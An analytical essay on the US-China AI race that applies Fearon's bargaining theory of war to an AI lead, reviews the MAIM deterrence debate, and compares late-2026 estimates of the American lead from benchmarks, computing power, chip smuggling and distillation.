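In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight when war harms both sides. They could avoid that harm by agreeing in advance to whatever the war would have decided.

In Fearon's model, states A and B divide something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. War is worth p − a to A, so A rejects any smaller share. War is worth 1 − p − b to B, so B will let A have anything up to p + b. Any division that gives A between p − a and p + b is therefore better for both sides than war.

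Suppose the United States and China have an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 of the value in dispute by fighting. Both would then rather accept any deal that gives the United States between 0.4 and 0.6 of that value than fight. If an AI lead raises the American chance of winning to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9. The worst deal the United States would accept (0.7) is then better than the best one it could have got before (0.6).

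So a lead improves the terms. But the range is 0.2 wide with or without the lead, so a peaceful deal exists either way. Anthropic claims that the prospects for talks with China are best when the United States is far ahead. That claim needs a further argument, because getting the United States better terms doesn't necessarily make a deal more likely.

A short lead may get the United States nothing. Suppose it and China are negotiating a permanent split of benefits worth 1 in each of ten periods, and the American lead will disappear after two. If China signs now, it gets at most 0.3 a period, or 3 in total. If it refuses, it gets nothing for two periods, but it can then settle for 0.4 a period, the least it would accept as an equal, for a total of 3.2. China therefore does better by waiting, unless the United States is willing to fight in the meantime.

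The two sides also need to agree on how much the lead matters. If Washington puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and Beijing still thinks the chances are even, Washington won't accept less than 0.7 and Beijing won't concede more than 0.6. Fearon gives the example of Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and an effective plan, but it couldn't prove this without giving the plan away. An AI lead could be just as hard to demonstrate. If an American model finds a way into Chinese military networks, Washington can gain leverage from it only by telling Beijing, which would let Beijing fix the weakness.

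### Why a rival may attack before the lead arrives

When both sides expect one of them to gain a lead, they face what Fearon calls a commitment problem. A deal would leave both better off than war, but the side gaining the lead can't be trusted to keep the deal once it is stronger.

This example again has ten periods, each worth 1. The two states are equal now, but after the first period an AI breakthrough will permanently raise one side's chance of winning a war to 0.8. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

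If the state that is about to fall behind fights now, it can expect 10 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it waits one period, its chance of winning drops to 0.2, and fighting over the remaining nine periods would bring it only 9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.7, so the leader has no reason to offer it more than that. Even if the leader gives it all of the first period to keep the peace, it gets only 1 + 1.7 = 2.7 in total, so it does better by attacking now.

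The leader would gladly promise an even split for all ten periods, which would give each side 5. But after the breakthrough it could demand more, and no court could enforce the promise. Neither state has to be aggressive or misjudge the other for this to lead to war. The state falling behind may fight even if it expects no later attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept. Fearon sees some of this in Germany's worry about Russia's growing army in 1914. He doubts that the worry alone caused the war, but thinks it made Germany more willing to risk one.

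Fearon's own version has no last period. Each period counts for a fraction δ of the one before, and the declining state attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the change. With δ at 0.9, an even chance at the start and a war cost of 0.1, the declining state attacks if the other's chance will rise above about 0.56. The ten-period example gives almost the same threshold. By this reckoning, a lead far smaller than the one advocates hope for would be enough to provoke an attack, if war were really this cheap.

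AI could also give an advantage to whoever strikes first, for example by disabling the other side's communications. If war costs each side 0.1, no deal is safe once striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 0.2. Fearon thinks such an advantage rarely causes war by itself and more often narrows the range of safe deals, which makes misjudgements and disputes over other matters harder to resolve.

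### Promises and limits that would remove the incentive

The state that is falling behind will prefer peace only if it expects at least 4.9 from waiting. This table shows the most it can get under four arrangements, assuming it gets everything available in the first period.

| What happens after the first period | Most the weaker state can expect |
|---|---|
| The leader's chance of winning jumps to 0.8 | 2.7 |
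| The leader's chance rises to 0.55 and stays there | 4.95 |
| The leader's chance rises by 0.05 a period until it reaches 0.8 | 4.95 |
| The leader's chance jumps to 0.8, but a binding deal guarantees the weaker state 0.45 a period | 5.05 |

Nobody can enforce a guaranteed share between great powers, so for the guarantee to work, the leader would have to give the weaker state some means of enforcing it itself. Fearon points out that a rising state may have good reason to limit its new strength or hand some of it over. European powers that gained territory once did something similar by allowing their rivals compensating gains. The equivalent in AI might be joint control of some computing power, or giving China the American models themselves rather than access that Washington can cut off.

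Concessions of this kind can create the same problem in reverse. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland. The Finns refused partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both wanted to avoid. A country that trades chips for a promise likewise strengthens the side that made the promise.

A cap on the leader's strength avoids the need for a guarantee, but it has to be verifiable. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that verification is unusually hard with AI because its civilian and military uses often look the same. Inspectors with enough access to tell them apart would also see a country's military and commercial secrets.

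In the gradual-rise row, the leader ends up exactly as strong as in the first row, but the weaker state never has a reason to attack, because it loses little in any one period and the leader can compensate it along the way. This gives Amodei's proposal to slow AI development a justification he doesn't emphasise. A slower pace could make a lead less provocative, provided the gap between the two countries also grows more slowly. If both slow down and one then suddenly pulls away, the weaker one could again have a reason to attack.

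Powell (2006) argues that disputes over apparently indivisible things are really commitment problems, because the two sides could always agree on a lottery or a payment instead if each trusted the other to honour the result. This argument can be applied to sole control of superintelligence, which some people would object can't be shared out and so leaves nothing to bargain over.

Making war more destructive helps less than one might expect, at least at first. If war does the weaker state 1 unit of damage instead of 0.1, the state gets 4 by fighting now. Waiting is also worth less, at 1.8, because the state's threat to fight later is weaker, so it still fights. Once the damage exceeds 4, the state gets less than 1 by fighting and at least 1 by waiting, so it waits. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that.

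### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Thirty years after his article on war, Fearon argued in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI is unlikely to give any country a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power. To do that, AI would have to let the country destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

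Fearon thinks even a superintelligence would fail at both tasks. A disarming strike requires thousands of steps to go right the first time, with no realistic test beforehand. The defender can add decoys, hide weapons better, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and place its forces at random, which an AI can't predict if it lacks the information. Near-perfect missile defence would push a rival towards other means of delivery, and Russia is already developing some, apparently because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon also expects delays between an AI's idea for a weapon and an army that can use it, because the idea must first go through factories, budgets and officers.

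The United States is vastly richer and better armed than North Korea, but it has not been able to make Kim Jong Un give up his nuclear weapons. Fearon compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. The states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the one that cares more about the issue may outbid the stronger one. If he is right, the 0.8 in the bargaining example applies to the wrong kind of contest, and an AI lead would gain the United States few concessions from China or Russia on anything they considered vital. It would help more in disputes they cared less about, and against countries without nuclear weapons, such as Iran.

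The opposing view comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper distinguishes two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue others with cyberweapons, advanced drones and the like while nuclear deterrence still held. With a "strategic monopoly", it could cancel that deterrence, perhaps by tracking submarines and mobile launchers or by building an effective missile shield. The paper treats superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military invention, so the advantage wouldn't depend on any single weapon.

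Fearon's answer to this style of argument is that if we may credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow, the only policy that makes sense is to destroy the technology everywhere. He adds that racing for it would be foolish too, since nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a threat being hard to conceive of doesn't make it improbable, and that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm them might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

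That warning against certainty is fair, but it isn't evidence that AI could find every submarine. Fearon names particular obstacles, and nobody in this exchange has shown how a country would overcome them in time to use a lead. His case is weaker on the transition. He accepts that AI might make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, and that a rival's efforts to restore its deterrent could themselves be dangerous. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act against everyone, so his argument gives no reason to worry less about loss of control.

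According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the winner of the race will not rule the world if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and if AI undermines deterrence, it gravely endangers international security whoever wins. A decisive lead would bring the most leverage if AI undermined deterrence, but a nuclear-armed rival would then also have the strongest reason to act before the lead was established.

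### What might lead a government to strike

Beliefs can cause a war even if Fearon is right about the weapons. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a preventive attack on an AI programme depends on what leaders expect AI to do, and on whether they think an attack would work with consequences they could accept. Burdette and Demelash, also at RAND, set out a framework of such factors in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The newsletter Import AI concluded from the research that convincing policymakers AI will change the world may itself make war more likely.

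Advocates of a US lead face a problem because Chinese officials can read their arguments too, including Aschenbrenner's essays. The more convincingly Americans argue that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, the more reason China has to stop the United States from building it first.

There are several reasons to doubt that China would attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not end the programme, and that both countries have nuclear weapons. Either one seems unlikely to start a war over what looks like a software business. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then steal or copy it and apply it faster. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba,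 and they think a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so the two countries could fight over AI there without either striking data centres on the other's soil.

Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack into three groups:

- A state can protect its AI industry, by hardening it or spreading it out, so that an attack would probably fail. This costs money, may slow the industry down, and does little good if the attacker can find one weak point.
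- It can threaten to retaliate. Nuclear weapons make this convincing against a large missile attack, but much less so against limited sabotage, especially when nobody can prove who did it.
- It can reassure the rival, through openness or shared technology, that leaving the programme alone is the better choice.

Only reassurance deals with the commitment problem directly. The other two make an attack more harmful to the rival but leave it just as worried about what will happen if it doesn't attack.

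### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM rests on the assumption that rivals will attack AI projects they fear. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a superpower faces disaster if a rival builds superintelligence, whether or not the rival can control it, so the superpower will want to disable the project first. They believe it could, since big data centres are hard to hide or defend and AI companies are easy to spy on. Each side therefore has to assume that a bid for dominance will fail. Hendrycks and colleagues call this the default because it applies without any formal agreement between governments.

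*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder that runs from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres and, at the top, wider hostilities. Most of its proposals are meant to keep disputes on the lower rungs. It recommends that governments tell each other what they would regard as intolerable, build data centres away from cities, keep advanced chips from reckless groups and accept inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. It also recommends that they not fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

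MAIM challenges the usual case for a lead by implying that pursuing one can provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to stay competitive and make more of its own chips, but they expect China to disable an openly declared American project to monopolise superintelligence. In the bargaining example, sabotage that kept the two sides permanently equal would raise the weaker state's expected payoff from 2.7 to 4.9, so it would be worthwhile if the resulting losses were below 2.2. That makes sabotage tempting to a country that would never start a nuclear war. It also means a leader can't count on keeping a 12- to 24-month advantage once that advantage frightens its rival.

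The argument depends on China being frightened enough to threaten sabotage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists as its first premise that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence. Disempowerment here means the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power. If Beijing shares Fearon's doubts, it has much less reason to threaten sabotage.

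### Deterring what a rival can't see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold accepts the aim of MAIM but doubts that either government can see enough of the other's progress to make it work. Chips and data centres are visible, but a new algorithm may matter as much and is harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and the work is spread over many labs and sites. Spying could also provoke a confrontation, since an agent sent to monitor a rival's technology can also steal it.

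Arnold distinguishes two errors. A government might sabotage a rival that is stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or it might miss a real breakthrough and do nothing. If each government fears the second error more, and knows that the other does too, both have a reason to act early on poor evidence. This is Fearon's problem of private information, made harder because a lab's own staff may not know how close they are to a breakthrough.

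Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made a more basic objection in March 2025. Deterrence normally works by threatening something worse than giving in, but under MAIM a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is sabotaged. It might as well defy the threat, since the sabotage may fail. If sabotage succeeds 70% of the time, a state that defies the threat still has a 30% chance of keeping its programme, while one that complies has none. They also objected that threatening sabotage is coercive, and warned that a government might attack too soon on bad intelligence.

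Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to these and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They answer the charge of coercion by saying that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They partly concede the RAND analysts' main point, but say MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined rival. They argue that the threat would force the rival to spend heavily on protection and might steer it towards less alarming methods. If the rival continued anyway, everyone would know its intentions.

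Hendrycks and Khoja also defend drawing a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. David Abecassis, another critic, thought this might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react. They answer that most projections allow months or years, and that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. The United States has never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

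The comparison with the power grid is less reassuring than it sounds, because a blackout is obvious to everyone while a recursion would happen gradually inside a company. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in the use of AI coding agents. A foreign government would have to judge when help from AI had become full automation, and its target would have a strong incentive to dispute that judgment. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement. Under those forms, the two countries would be bargaining over the limits that Fearon's model calls for, as well as making threats.

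Other RAND analysts would rather reduce what the winner gains. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first, so that the United States could avoid an all-out race driven by the belief that the winner takes everything. In the bargaining example, resilience would lower the leader's chance of winning from 0.8 towards 0.5. If China became resilient too, it would have less reason either to attack an American lead or to make concessions because of it.

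## How far ahead the United States is: model scores and computing power

In late 2026, estimates of the American lead over China ranged from about two to nine months. They differ mostly because people use different tests and compare different models.

### From scores to months

The usual way to measure the lag is to take the score of the follower's best model on a test and find when the leader's models first reached that score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as the time between that date and the release of the follower's model. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched a score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

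Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model as of early December, which comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On the Progress Index, a scale that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, Kimi scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September. The lag then depends on which date one counts to:

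| Event | Date | Days since 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot offers Kimi as a paid online service | 23 October | 52 |
| Moonshot publishes the weights | 4 November | 64 |
| Raschka makes the calculation | 3 December | 93 |

Moonshot took 52 days to match Anthropic in public. The best open-weight model now equals American technology that is 93 days old, and that figure grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. An analyst who publishes just before a big Chinese release will therefore report a longer American lead than one who publishes just after it.

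A new American model can widen the gap in points overnight, but it doesn't change the gap in days, which depends on when an American model first passed Kimi. At its launch, Kimi scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's other scale, the Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, and by early December Kimi trailed the top closed models (those available only through the developer's own service) by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

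The research group Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. But it also estimates that the top score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes about seven months. Part of the difference is probably because scores rise in jumps. The first American model to pass a rival's score usually overshoots it, which makes the lag look shorter than the trend suggests.

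### How the choice of test changes the answer

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested until then. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI (2026) published the scores, and a few of them show where the extra six months come from:

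| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

The mathematics and science tests are no longer useful for comparing these models, because every model scores 90% or more on them. To combine easy and hard tests, CAISI uses a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then fits these values to all the results. On CAISI's reported scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4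 Pro 800, so on a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

Two of CAISI's tests, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, use questions that developers can't look up. When questions are published, a developer can train a model on them, or on close imitations, and raise its score without making it much more useful. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Training aimed at the public tests would produce this pattern, but the private tests may also contain more of the long practical tasks at which these models are weaker.

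CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it didn't pick the ones that favored American models. However, it is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls.

The contrast was even sharper for Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and that the American lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. A week after the launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that it trailed the best American models at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit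 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. The study did not estimate the gap in months, and it based Kimi's overall cyber score on a single benchmark. CAISI had similarly found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out but still well below the strongest closed American models.

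*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an American model from June. Kimi was 52 days behind at launch on a general index, but four months or more behind at hacking.

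### The late-2026 estimates side by side

In *America and China*, a November essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, the analyst Dan Wang wrote that American labs lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. He cites no source for the figure. In October, Barry had compared open and closed models for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of only 3% between the two countries. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several more comparisons, including a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

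| Source | Date in 2026 | What the estimate compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 3 months |
| Freedom Frequency | November | American and Chinese labs, no test named | 6–9 months |
| Barry | October | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| China Daily | October | Top American and Chinese models | 3% |
| Epoch AI | September | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | 7 months |
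| CAISI | May | American and Chinese models, five fields | 8 months |

The 3% comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, which put the gap at 15% early in the year, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Nobody can convert a percentage gap into months without the leader's past scores on the same scale, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored 6% lower than GPT-5.5 on the science questions and 44% lower on PortBench. A 3% gap could mean that China has almost caught up or that the tests have become too easy. China Daily, a state newspaper, also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts China two to three months behind, close to Raschka's figure.

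Barry's estimate is based on GLM-5.3, which was the top open-weight model for hacking a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The estimate may therefore be slightly out of date, although AISI thinks the cyber gap has stayed roughly the same since July.

Raschka and Epoch AI sort models by whether anyone can download them, not by country. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so people quote these figures as China's lag. But a Chinese lab could have a better model that it keeps closed, and Anthropic has noticed Chinese labs starting to do this. Ergo, an open-weight model from the American company Amazon, is 177 days behind the frontier, which shows that an open-weight model's lag isn't necessarily its country's lag.

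All these estimates leave out models that labs have built but not released, so the true lead could be longer or shorter. If American labs use a model internally for three months before release and Chinese labs for one, the real lead is two months longer than the public one. This could close some of the gap between Raschka's three months and the longer estimates, but outsiders don't know when labs start using their models internally. Unreleased models also make it hard to tell whether a lead is making developers more careful, because a lab that holds back a finished model for six months of safety work looks the same on a public index as a lab that has lost six months of its lead.

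### Seven times the computing power

The United States leads China by much more in chips than in model scores. Wang puts American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's, again without a source, but the figure fits Epoch AI's data. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI works this out from customs records, which it can do because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The average AI chip in China is therefore a little over half as powerful as the world average. Of the 60 or so largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July, three were in China (Liang,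 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

Anthropic cites an analysis that estimates Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the same percentages, based on a comparison of the two companies' plans. This gap is much larger than sevenfold because it compares only what one Chinese company and one American company make in a year. China also has the American chips it has bought, legally or otherwise. The 4% therefore shows how little Huawei could replace if those supplies stopped, and it could change if Huawei beats its plans.

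Epoch AI estimates that the world's additions of AI computing power grow about 2.5-fold each year. If China's capacity grew at that rate, it would take about 25 months to close the sevenfold gap with today's American level. Yet Chinese models are only three to nine months behind American ones.

Some of that difference has an innocent explanation. American companies divide their chips among several competing labs and use many of them to serve customers, so no single lab has seven times DeepSeek's computing power for training. Chinese engineers have also learned to get more from each chip. But Epoch AI counts chips by location, so China's share excludes chips that a Chinese company uses to train its models in Malaysia.

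### Smuggling, renting and distillation

The evidence for smuggling is fairly good, though the total is uncertain. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the difference as a sign of hidden chip shipments. A gap this large is hard to explain by paperwork alone, though trade records often disagree for ordinary reasons. In a separate case that no court has yet decided, American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

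Renting chips is easier to trace because it is mostly legal. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

Distillation is harder to assess. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). There is little doubt that the practice is common. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut that saves labs from building their own supply of training data. Sources disagree about how much of China's progress it explains. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Reuters quoted an American official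 who said Washington considers it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors. These are anonymous opinions rather than measurements, and the official's government wants restrictions that the claim would justify.

In the autumn, American labs strengthened their defences against distillation, and for about two months no Chinese company released a notable flagship model. Many people took this as confirmation that Chinese labs depended on copying. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, treats the release as a direct counterexample and reports Moonshot's claim that its earlier model, K3, owed its gains to original changes in architecture.

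The release counts against the strongest version of the American claim, that Chinese labs would stall once they lost easy access to American models. It doesn't settle whether Moonshot used distillation, because the company could have collected American models' outputs before the defences went up, or found ways around them. A new architecture doesn't rule out distillation either, since a developer can still train a newly designed model on another model's outputs.

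### Whether export controls preserve the lead

The consultant Paul Triolo objects that export controls are costly and speed up China's efforts to become self-reliant. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei instead, which gives Huawei money and experience, while Nvidia loses revenue it could have spent on research.

Anthropic replies that China began investing heavily in chips years before the controls, through the Made in China 2025 plan and a national investment fund, and still can't make enough advanced chips or enough of the fast memory they need. China also still can't get the most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Anthropic also cites Chinese executives who say a shortage of chips is their main constraint. One of them described the effect of getting American chips as "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would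 slow China's own efforts. That executive would benefit from the imports but has no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage American policy is doing.

This answers the claim that controls created China's drive for self-reliance, though the controls may still have affected its speed. The drive no longer seems to depend on Washington. By Wang's account, Beijing restricts purchases of Nvidia chips so that Chinese companies will buy domestic ones. Huawei would therefore keep many of its customers even if the United States lifted its controls.

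Much of the disagreement is about timing. Wang thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to American ones. If the most consequential AI arrives around 2028, as Anthropic expects, a lead now far outweighs the drawback of a faster Chinese chip industry in 2036. If that AI takes 15 years to arrive, the controls may have helped to build the competitor they were meant to hold back, and China would have plenty of electricity. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. Wang used to think these strengths would prevail in the long run, but has become more doubtful as the gap in chips has grown.

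The American share of new computing power has grown, but the lead in models hasn't. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64. Supporters of export controls blame the loopholes, while critics conclude that chips matter less than US officials think. It's hard to say who is right without knowing how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited American chips. But the controls have probably slowed Chinese labs to some extent, judging by the labs' own testimony.

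### Is a lead of 12 to 24 months attainable?

The longest of these estimates, from private tests, puts the present lead at eight to ten months. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead on AI infrastructure. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028.

How much would China have to slow down? Suppose it is four months behind at the end of 2026, so that its models match American ones from August. If it is 12 months behind at the end of 2028, its models will then match American ones from the end of 2027. It will have covered 16 months of American progress in 24 months, or two thirds of the American pace. The same calculation for other starting points gives these results:

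| Lead at the end of 2026 | Lead at the end of 2028 | China's pace relative to the American one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 67% |
| 4 months | 24 months | 17% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 83% |
| 8 months | 24 months | 33% |

A 12-month lead looks attainable. Chinese labs would have to slow moderately relative to American ones, which could happen through tighter controls and better defences against distillation, or if AI speeds up research mainly in the labs with the most chips. A 24-month lead would require Chinese labs to progress at a third of the American pace or less, and nothing close to that has happened in the past two years.

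Tighter chip controls alone probably wouldn't achieve this. Anthropic cites a study estimating that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times China's computing power. At the growth rate Epoch AI found, going from seven times to 11 equals about six more months of growth in computing power. This is only a rough guide because the two ratios come from different studies, and adding six months to the lead in chips has not so far added six months to the lead in models. If Anthropic is right, the lag on tests like CAISI's should reach about ten months by the end of 2027, even at the low end of Anthropic's range.

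## How the American and Chinese states direct AI

The United States could waste a 12-month lead in AI. How a country uses a lead depends on who decides when a model is released, who pays for it and who can refuse an order. The United States and China differ on all three, though less sharply than "democratic" and "authoritarian" suggest.

### Who sets the aims

China's government issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. Its main programme now is the AI+ Initiative, which promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, research, education and government services. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee in April that the goal is to speed up a wide range of industries and that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, and Kristy Loke,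 an independent researcher, connected the initiative to a larger economic plan in which Beijing wants to stop depending on low-cost exports and expects AI to help.

Trump called his AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". He had already revoked an order by Joe Biden that required AI companies to report basic safety information (Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*). The plan called for removing more barriers to innovation, and the administration also pledged to promote exports of American chips and models.

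In both countries, companies decide which models to build next. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI even though Chinese policymakers haven't made it a goal. But the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private effort towards it, Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. Segal thinks the stability of that arrangement is one of China's advantages, and finds no settled balance between the government and AI companies in the United States.

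### Who pays

American companies and their investors pay for nearly all of American AI. The first two figures in the table come from Segal and the others from Chan.

| Who pays | Amount | Period or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US government, AI research outside defence | $3.3 billion | Fiscal year 2025 |
| US private investors | Over $109 billion | 2024 |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft (planned) | $650 billion | 2026 |
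| Alibaba (planned) | Over $53 billion | Three years |
| China's national venture capital fund (total) | $138 billion | Robotics and other AI with a body is one key target |

Federal research money comes to about 3% of the private total, so Washington can't do much to steer AI through its budget. Chinese companies also pay for their own models, but they have far less to spend. The four American companies plan to spend, on average, about nine times as much in 2026 as Alibaba plans to spend in a typical year.

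Beijing puts its own money and authority mainly into chips. In 2014 it set out to lead every major part of the semiconductor industry by 2030, and Chan compares the current effort to the Manhattan Project. The government supports firms trying to replace foreign chipmaking machines, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get around American controls. Chinese foundries hope to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within a year or two. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machine that China can't buy, though a commercial version is probably years away.

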